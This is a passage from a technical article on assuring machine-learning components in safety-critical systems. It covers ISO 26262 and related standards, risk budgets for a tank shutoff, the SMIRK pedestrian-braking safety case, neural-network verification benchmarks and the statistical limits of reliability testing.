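Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and score the combination for severity (how badly someone could be hurt, from 0 to 3), exposure (how common the situation is, from 0 to 4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm, from 0 to 3). The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the most demanding. If no score is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the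 scores. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and a lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a steering assistant pulls a car towards the next lane on a motorway. Severity might be 3 and exposure 4. If nearly every driver could hold the wheel straight, controllability would be 1 and the total 8, which means ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody is holding the wheel, so controllability becomes 3 and the total 10, which means ASIL D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level is assigned to the safety goal that addresses the hazard, and that the requirements engineers derive from that goal inherit it. The same steering network could therefore face stricter requirements if the manufacturer removed the driver.

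ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a hazard like the lighter solvent would fall outside it even in a car. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a function that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who use it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness, such as low sun shining into a camera. Other examples are a person crossing away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe, and, for the tank's gauge, a delivery of lighter solvent.

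For learned components, hazards that arise without a malfunction probably matter more than those caused by one, because a network that misreads an unusual scene is usually running exactly the calculation its developers installed.

### The tank's risk budget

STPA produces no probabilities, since analysts deliberately consider the worst case without arguing about how likely it is. The risk budget therefore needs a separate calculation, but an engineer should first check whether the hazard can be removed. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety describes the order of preference in IEC 61508, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For example, if the vessel that supplies the tank held less than the tank's free space, no command from the network could cause an overflow.

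Suppose that isn't practical, and the owner decides to tolerate one death from this tank per 100,000 years. Someone is within range of an overflow 10% of the time, and 10% of overflows with someone in range are fatal. So 1% of overflows kill someone, and the tolerable overflow rate is 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

The network, meanwhile, brings the tank to the point of overflowing about once in two years. Each of these events is a demand on the shutoff, a separate device with its own gauge and its own valve. The permitted probability that it fails on demand is:

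tolerable overflow rate ÷ demand rate = 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

The shutoff may fail on at most one demand in 500 (0.002), which is within the SIL 2 range of 0.001 to 0.01. In a chemical plant, the engineer would normally follow IEC 61511, which *AI at work* (2021) describes as the functional-safety standard for the process industry. A SIL 2 label alone would not be enough, because a shutoff that failed on 0.008 of demands could carry the same label, and the tank would overflow four times as often as the budget allows.

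The demand rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If it comes from two near-overflows in four years of operation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6 a year (the upper 95% confidence limit). The shutoff would then have to fail on no more than about 0.0006 of demands. It would also no longer count as a low-demand function, so the engineer would have to use the hourly failure rates in IEC 61508. The estimate also applies to only one version of the network, so the demand rate may no longer be 0.5 a year once the network is retrained. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns that the complexity AI adds to a system can damage its integrity, especially when changes become necessary.

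A better network would help, but it could not replace the shutoff. The lowest failure rate HSE allows anyone to claim for a control system that is not safety-related is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 failures a year. Even if the network achieved that rate, the shutoff would need to fail no more than about once in 90 demands.

### When protection is learned or shares a gauge

Now suppose a conventional controller moves the valve, with the same 0.5 demands a year, and a neural network watches the tank through a camera and triggers the shutoff. The permitted failure probability of 0.002 per demand covers the camera, the network and the shutoff valve together. If the shutoff valve fails on 0.001 of demands, only 0.001 is left for the other two. Even if the camera never fails, the network has to recognise at least 999 overfills in 1,000, including those at night or with vapour on the lens. Overfills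 happen about once in two years, so the plant's own experience could never confirm that the network meets this requirement.

A shared gauge causes a different problem. Suppose the learned controller and the shutoff both rely on the same pressure gauge, and faulty readings from it cause one in ten of the situations where the shutoff is needed. The shutoff will not act in those situations, however well it is built.

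| Arrangement | Overflows a year | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, independent shutoff that fails on 0.002 of demands | 0.001 | Just within it |
| Same, but a shared gauge causes 10% of demands | 0.051 | 51 times too many |
| Conventional controller, learned shutoff that misses 3% of overfills | 0.015 | 15 times too many |
| Learned controller with no shutoff | 0.5 | 500 times too many |

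With the shared gauge, the tank overflows about once in 20 years. The gauge accounts for 0.05 overflows a year and all other causes together for 0.0009, so a better shutoff would make almost no difference.

A second pressure gauge would protect against one gauge sticking, but not against the lighter solvent, which would make both gauges read low. A radar gauge would still give the right level because it measures the distance to the surface. Changes like this are cheap while the tank is still being designed. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that 70% to 90% of safety-related design decisions are made at the concept stage, and that changing them later can be enormously expensive.

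### Where the tank falls in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 combines the usage levels described earlier, A1 to D, with a technology class from I to III. The class depends on how far engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sets out the combinations as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
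|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The tank's learned controller is at level C. It isn't part of the safety function, but it affects how often the shutoff acts, and the technical report gives a change in demand rate as its example of level C. A network that triggers the shutoff is at level A1. A model inside the shutoff system that only monitors the valve for wear would be at A2, and one that helps engineers write the shutoff's program would be at level B. Level D requires full separation from the safety function, which would be hard to argue for a controller that creates the demands on it.

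The class is harder to determine. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand could be Class I. The tank's network has only a few inputs, so engineers might be able to test it across the whole range of levels and flows, which would support Class II. If they can't find adequate methods, it is Class III, and the technical report gives no way to justify it at level C. At usage levels A1 to C, training has to take place during development, so the tank's network has to stay fixed between releases. Only level D allows a component to keep learning in operation.

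Model size does not directly determine a system's position on either axis. A network with a few hundred parameters is at A1 if it triggers the tank's shutoff, and a very large language model that summarises old maintenance records on an isolated computer might be at D. Size can matter indirectly, because a deep network is harder to review than a simple formula and so is more likely to fall into Class II or III.

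Designers have a reason to claim level D, because existing methods are then enough for any class. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) claim it for a system that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship refuels. The forecasts let operators act early, while a separate conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The researchers had no open data from a ship's tank space, so they tested the models on releases in an open-ended channel.

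The separation is real, but level D is debatable. The forecasts are meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer, which resembles the technical report's example of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could lead operators to wait, so that the shutdown has to act more often. Flehmig and colleagues also feed the same sensor readings to the forecasts and the shutdown, so a sensor that reads low could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown. These concerns don't make the design a bad one, but classifying it as level C would add requirements for the AI.

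### STPA on a learned drone controller

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) changed the method in *RL-STPA* because it is difficult to look inside a network. They studied a simulated delivery drone whose controller had learned by trial and error over 20 million time steps. Because they could not divide the network into parts, they divided the mission into phases: take-off and travel, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then treated "avoid the obstacle" as the command, went through the four ways it could be unsafe, and flew the drone in harder conditions to see which occurred.

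The drone passed a single tree in all 20 flights without wind, and three trees close together in 90%. With one tree, its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures in medium wind to steering corrections that were too weak or too strong. They limited the conditions of use and planned more training in wind, but do not report whether the retraining worked.

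Their conclusion is more favourable than their results justify. They had defined flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even in the calm flights that counted as successes. They still judged it safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres a second, where it failed about once in 20 flights. With a risk budget, they would have had to say whether that rate was tolerable. Their method also includes sensor noise, delays and fog as possible causes, but the published results cover only wind and obstacles.

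*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using STPA for the most capable general models, because hazards can come from the system around a model as well as from inside it. To show that a modest effort can be useful, it cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it supports using STPA for complex software more than for learned components. The figure of four incidents is also a judgement made afterwards.

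### Can an analysis show that it is complete?

Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". That is reasonable for the categories themselves, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can be wrong only in its content, timing or duration. But if a drawing of a tank leaves out the drain line, sorting valve commands into the four kinds will not reveal the omission. Nobody can prove that a list of causes is complete, because that would require a complete list to compare it with.

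People who work on these methods largely concede that the methods can miss hazards. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, write that some hazards stay undiscovered after the analysis or appear later as conditions change, and that testing will not find every triggering condition either. Following the law does not solve this problem. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, find no explanation in the EU's Machinery Regulation or its AI Act of why meeting the requirements should be enough to make a machine safe.

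The tank example suggests why an incomplete analysis can still be good enough. An independent shutoff responds to the level in the tank, so it can stop an overfill whether the cause is a blocked outlet, a badly designed reward or something nobody thought of. The analysts therefore don't need to predict every mistake the network could make, but they do need to identify the right hazard and find the things that could defeat the shutoff, such as a shared gauge or the drain line that bypasses both valves. There are far fewer of these, though the analysts could still miss some. A car is a harder case, because no single measurement shows that it is about to hurt someone, and stopping is not always safe.

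Engineers can also use the budget to detect errors in their analysis early. At 0.5 demands a year, the chance of three or more in the first year is about 1.4%. If the shutoff acts three times that year, the engineers have good reason to distrust their estimate and look for the scenario they missed, even though the tank has never overflowed.

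## How the learned component is specified, trained and verified

Some of the requirements that hazard analysis produces apply to the learned component. The tank's network, for example, has to command the valve shut by the time the gauge reads 3.8 metres. Engineers can check that requirement directly because it contains a number and refers to something the network receives as input. A requirement such as "recognise pedestrians" does neither, so engineers have to replace it with statements they can train for and test.

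*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for assuring a learned component. Each stage ends with a written argument based on its evidence, and together these arguments make up the component's part of the safety case. Engineers can return to an earlier stage at any time, for instance to collect more data after a failed test.

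| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The hazard analysis missed something |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; review results | The numbers have no link to a tolerable risk |
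| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data omit a condition of use |
| 4. Training | The model's requirements; development data | The model; a log of design choices; internal test results | The model learns quirks of its training data |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; unused data | Independent test results or proofs | The new data resemble the old too closely |
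| 6. Deployment | The model; system requirements; operating scenarios | Tests of the whole system; a log of known errors | The model passes but the system does not |

AMLAS assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct, so it is unlikely to reveal a hazard that the earlier analysis missed. It is also mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses on traditional components such as image classifiers rather than large language models.

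### From a hazard to numerical requirements

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the code, the safety case and 185 gigabytes of data. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, and when one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. The car brakes at full force if the network finds one and a separate monitor, of a kind discussed below, does not reject the image as unlike the training data.

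SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

They identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which could be fatal too, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. To control these hazards, the team required the network to:

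- detect pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- produce no more than 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres
- miss a pedestrian at most once in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences
- locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres
- process at least ten images a second.

The limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses, which makes sense because the driver cannot counteract unnecessary braking. It would still allow 36 false detections an hour if the network ran continuously at ten images a second. SMIRK's design makes this figure more reasonable, because the network's output matters only when the radar has already signalled an imminent collision.

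At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, and the camera takes 40 images in that time. The network's errors are systematic, so if it misses a person in one image, it is likely to miss the same person in the next. A 7% miss rate therefore doesn't make 40 misses in a row practically impossible, as it would if misses were independent. The requirement on five-image sequences accounts for repeated misses better than a plain percentage, but only over half a second.

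The weak point is where the numbers come from. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research, then checked by experiment that the 93% was workable for SMIRK. The tank's permitted failure rate was calculated from a tolerable number of deaths. Without a similar calculation for SMIRK, an assessor can confirm that the network meets its requirements but not that the requirements are strict enough.

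### Data in place of a specification

Training examples stand in for a specification, so they need their own requirements. Borg and colleagues sorted these requirements into four groups: the data should be relevant to the design domain, cover it completely, represent different people in a balanced way and carry accurate labels. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and sometimes partly hidden. Each label is a box around a pedestrian, at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

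The team generated the images in the simulator. They ran 616 scenarios for each of eight digital people, varying the speed, direction and starting position. They also sent five simple shapes, such as a cone and a sphere, across the road as objects that should not trigger the brakes.

The developers then divided the data by figure. They trained the network on three of the adults, tested it on two more, and kept the remaining three figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for verification. If the same figures had appeared in both training and verification, the network could have scored well just by learning what those figures looked like.

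This division makes the verification more demanding, but it also shows why a requirement on a whole data set can mislead. The team chose the mix of pedestrian figures to resemble the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with some extra women, so 12.5% of the pedestrian images show a child. All of those images are in the verification set, so the network trained on no images of children.

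A more serious gap is in the training examples of things other than pedestrians. A camera on a real road records bins, signposts, animals and shadows without anyone planning it, but the simulator shows only what someone has put there, so the network's non-pedestrian examples were empty scenery and a cylinder. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data is an open question. Real data sets cannot be complete either. Paterson and colleagues point out that nobody can supply every image a camera might record in an open environment.

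### What the tests found

SMIRK's network is a standard object detector, YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score. The developers set the minimum score for a detection so that, on images held back from training, false detections stayed within the limit. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box and the true box share at least half of the area they cover together.

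Engineers who had not helped develop the network then ran the verification on 208,884 images. The last column of the table adds SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
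| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates understate the network's performance because the engineers divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the images that contained a pedestrian, the network detected the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and in 98.0% with the check.

The network alone produced too many false detections on the new figures and shapes, so the developers' choice of confidence score did not carry over to them. Some of these errors were harmless. For example, a badly fitting box around a distant child counted as a false detection, although braking would have been right.

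The check for unfamiliar images solved this problem. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections, but it also added 2,762 misses, all less than 50 metres from the car. Of these misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification images, and 13 were of the businesswoman. Without the check, the network had found both almost every time. The check apparently took the worker, a type of figure missing from the training data, for something other than a pedestrian. The overall miss rate still met its limit, so a reader who saw only that figure would not notice the problem. SMIRK also continues to ignore an object once the check has rejected it, so one such mistake can prevent braking altogether.

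The requirement on five-image sequences allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the check in place, SMIRK's rate is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy only because the team published the whole safety case, which few manufacturers do.

For the deployment stage, the team tested the complete system in simulated traffic. The pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, and the team selected 25 meant to include every pair of values at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a simple shape. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and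 the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before hitting them. In the other, someone ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. The network had recognised the pedestrian both times, so a better network would not have helped.

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have enough evidence that the network is safe within SMIRK's design domain. They do not extend this conclusion to real roads, and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, but expect the data and deployment stages to change most. The case also does not cover deliberate attacks or people sitting or lying on the road. It would not have covered the pedestrian in the Tempe crash either, because she was crossing in the evening with a bicycle.

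### Proving a property for every input

Borg and colleagues relied on testing because it is the more mature option for networks like theirs. But tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, and a later section discusses how many tests it would take to support a claim of a low failure rate. Formal verification means trying to prove a property mathematically for a whole range of inputs. The property has the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that set". For the tank, the region could be every gauge reading of 3.8 metres or more combined with every possible flow reading, and the set would be the commands that shut the valve.

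Many networks are built from piecewise-linear units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Finding the network's largest possible output is difficult because different inputs switch different units on. If the same units were always on, the whole network would be one linear formula and the calculation would be routine.

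Suppose the gauge reads 3.8 metres and only x varies, where x is the flow meter's reading minus its usual value and lies between −1 and 1. Unit A outputs x when x is positive, and zero otherwise. Unit B outputs −x when x is negative, and zero otherwise. The valve command is A + B, and the valve stays shut if the command is below 1.5.

A solver might first find the range of each unit separately. A and B can each be at most 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 on the command. This is over the limit of 1.5, so the solver then considers the two states of unit A. If x is positive, B is zero and the command equals x. If x is zero or negative, A is zero and the command equals −x. The command is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for every x in the range.

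A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off, far too many to try one by one. The ranges often show that a unit can only be on, or only off, within the region. The solver splits the problem on the uncertain units and drops a branch as soon as its range is tight enough. It eventually finds a proof or a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or runs out of time.

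Even a successful proof for the tank would apply to the gauge reading rather than the liquid, so it would not protect against the lighter solvent.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early example is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible instructions, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A property might require that the network never advise flying straight when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

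In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a solver called Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition uses 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026 three tools settled all of them, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds, though one of the harder proofs took 13. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017.

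Each of the 47 failures is a counterexample that shows engineers the exact situation in which the network breaks the rule, so they can decide whether to retrain the network, restrict its use or correct a badly chosen rule.

### How far the solvers have come

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks. The time limits are averages per property.

| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
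|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a simulated drone | 275 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

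The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The solver proved every property of the largest network in the table and none of those for the traffic-sign networks. The input region that a property covers also matters. Some properties for the photograph classifier allowed only a single pixel to change, while those for the traffic-sign networks allowed changes to every pixel. The traffic-sign networks also use units that jump between −1 and +1.

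Kaulen isolated the effect of network size by training three pairs of image classifiers, with the networks in each pair differing only in width (the number of units per layer). Kaulen then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 properties per network. In one pair, the share of properties it could not settle rose from 6.6% for the standard network to 14.3% for the wider one. In another it rose from 2.4% to 4.0%, and in the third it stayed at 1.3%. So larger networks are generally harder to verify, but the effect depends on the training and the property.

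In the pair with the biggest difference, the wider network classified 85.4% of images correctly, against 83.5% for the narrower one. But the share of images that it classified correctly and that the solver could prove stable under small pixel changes was lower, at 60.3% against 66.0%. A developer who needed proofs for a safety case might therefore prefer the narrower network despite its lower accuracy.

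SMIRK's detector would be considerably harder for these tools to verify than the closest benchmark, which uses a much-reduced object detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels. SMIRK's camera images have over 130 times as many pixels. On the small detector, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties and left six unsettled. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are still difficult to verify even when they are tiny. On two transformer image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties unsettled.

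### Can engineers trust the solver?

Solvers can be wrong. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of those transformer properties. The benchmark's designers had removed cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other benchmarks, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its makers had written it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want solvers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce the need to trust the solver.

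Rounding also complicates verification. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car or plant rounds every result. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties and two other tools found counterexamples to 17. These total 51, so at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because the competition's rules accept counterexamples that break the property within a small rounding tolerance. For a safety limit, engineers can avoid most of this problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

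### From the network to the control loop

Each command from the network changes its next input, so a proof about a single output does not show that the process stays safe over time. To check this, engineers can calculate every state the process could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can do this calculation, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over a set period.

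A safety certificate is a function that marks some states of a process as acceptable, so that safety can be proved without following each step. A solver has to prove that every marked state is safe and that the controller always takes the process from a marked state to another marked state. A process that starts in a marked state then never leaves the marked states. In the competition, the solver has to prove this for every state within fixed bounds, which is stronger than a proof about states near a few examples. Three tools settled all 12 cases, but the systems are small, with only two to six numbers describing their state.

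The drone benchmark tests stability, meaning whether the controller brings the drone back to a steady position after a disturbance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 properties, while no other tool proved any. These results depend on a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. If that network is wrong somewhere, the proof may not apply to a real drone.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

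For cameras, the usual property is that the output for a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A proof for one of SMIRK's images could show that no slight change in brightness would make the component miss the construction worker in it. The proof would not cover an image of the same worker one step further on, or of anyone else.

Engineers would like to prove that the network recognises every pedestrian. To state this in a form that a solver can check, they would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, and if someone could, it could be used in place of the network. Better solvers do not remove this obstacle, because they still need a statement to prove.

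Researchers have found input regions that are more meaningful than changes to individual pixels, but these are still narrow. One benchmark covers the images a camera would record if it moved or turned slightly. α,β-CROWN proved or disproved 99 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but some of them allow the camera to move only a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a car at 70 km/h moves almost two metres between images at SMIRK's frame rate.

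A more promising approach uses a second network to generate the images. In a benchmark on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that change the appearance of the scene. The second network turns these into a picture, which the controller uses to steer. The property requires the controller's output to stay close to that of a simpler formula, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 cases and disproved the other. This approach covers a range of positions and scenes instead of tiny changes to one photograph, but only as the second network depicts them. Engineers still have to test whether its pictures match what a real camera would record on a wet taxiway.

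## How much testing can prove

Formal proofs cover only narrow properties, so most of the evidence that a learned component is reliable comes from testing. Engineers therefore need to know how many trials a claim requires. Showing that failures are very rare often takes more trials than anyone can run.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose the tank's shutoff is allowed to fail on at most 0.002 of demands, and fails at exactly that rate. It works on any one demand with probability 0.998, and on n independent demands in a row with probability 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5% after 1,497 demands. So if engineers see no failure in about 1,500 demands, either the shutoff fails less often than its limit allows, or they got a lucky result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the shutoff meets its limit.

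For a small failure probability p, the chance of n successes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np). This falls to 0.05 when np is about 3, so engineers need about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p. The rule also works for miles or hours if p is a failure rate per mile or per hour.

A single failure raises the amount of testing required by more than half, because the chance of seeing at most one failure falls to 5% only when np reaches 4.74.

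| Claim | Needed with no failure | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| The shutoff fails on at most 0.002 of demands | 1,500 demands | 2,370 demands |
| A car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| A system fails dangerously at most once in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 541,000 years |

Engineers should choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan 1,500 demands but would extend the test to 2,370 after seeing one failure, a shutoff whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

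A good system can also fail the test. A shutoff twice as reliable as required has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 demands without a failure, and one ten times as reliable has a 74% chance.

At one demand every two years, the plant would need 3,000 years to collect 1,500 demands. But the engineers can raise the level on purpose, and at ten tests a day they would finish in five months. Nobody can speed up road miles in the same way. The death rate in the table is the US figure that Kalra and Paddock used in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They found that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their cars' reliability as measured by deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that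 test-driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release.

### One failure in a billion hours

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the failure rates expected of flight controls. Their example was a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

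They also examined several shortcuts, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut, for a system that rarely receives an input, is to test faster than real time by skipping the idle periods. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The tank's shutoff is testable for the same reason. A flight controller, however, processes ten or more inputs a second, so it has little idle time to skip.

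Engineers might also combine two programs. If each failed once in 10,000 demands, and they failed independently, both would fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to two neural networks trained on similar images, which may well miss the same pedestrian.

### Adding what engineers already know

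Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software-reliability researchers at City University in London, accepted this limit on testing. But they treated tests as one kind of evidence, to combine with what engineers already know about how a system was built and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics does this by expressing that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it as test results arrive.

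Choosing a prior is difficult because few engineers can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues address this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

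For the tank, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the shutoff fails on at most 0.0002 of demands, which is ten times better than required. The least favourable prior puts that 80% at exactly 0.0002. It puts the other 20% just above 0.002, where the shutoff is unacceptable but has the best chance of surviving the tests unnoticed. After 865 demands without a failure:

- The good shutoff would have survived with probability 0.841, and 0.8 × 0.841 = 0.673.
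- The bad one would have survived with probability 0.177, and 0.2 × 0.177 = 0.035.
- The assessor's confidence is now 0.673 ÷ (0.673 + 0.035) = 95%.

Other starting beliefs change the number of demands considerably.

| Confidence before testing | Failure probability believed | Failure-free demands to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | At most 0.0002 | 415 |
| 80% | At most 0.0002 | 865 |
| 50% | At most 0.0002 | 1,634 |
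| 80% | At most 0.001 | 1,556 |

The last two beliefs require more testing than the ordinary rule, which requires only 1,497 demands. However, the two 95% figures mean different things. The ordinary rule limits how often a bad shutoff would pass, while the Bayesian figure is the assessor's confidence that this shutoff is good enough.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a confident prior could make the required testing of an automated car feasible. But that confidence must be justified, which a manufacturer with thousands of similar shutoffs in service may be able to do. For a new neural network, a good score on test images is little help in deciding whether to start at 50% or 90%, and that choice changes the tank's testing requirement by a factor of four.

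Even with prior evidence, a target of one failure in a billion hours remains impractical to prove by testing. If assessors start with 80% confidence that the system is ten times better than the target, they still need almost 200,000 years without a failure, by the same calculation. They can justify stronger claims if they have grounds to believe that a program contains no faults at all, but that is much easier to argue for a short conventional program than for a pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to make some errors. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

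### When the count misleads

All these numbers hold only if the tests resemble real use. If the engineers ran all 1,500 overfills with the usual solvent, the results would not cover a delivery of lighter solvent, which makes the gauge read low. Road tests can be unrepresentative too. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes an automated fleet that began in parts of San Francisco where human crash rates were below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate on its routes was more than 30% above the average. Miles driven before the launch would have been weak evidence of the fleet's safety after it.

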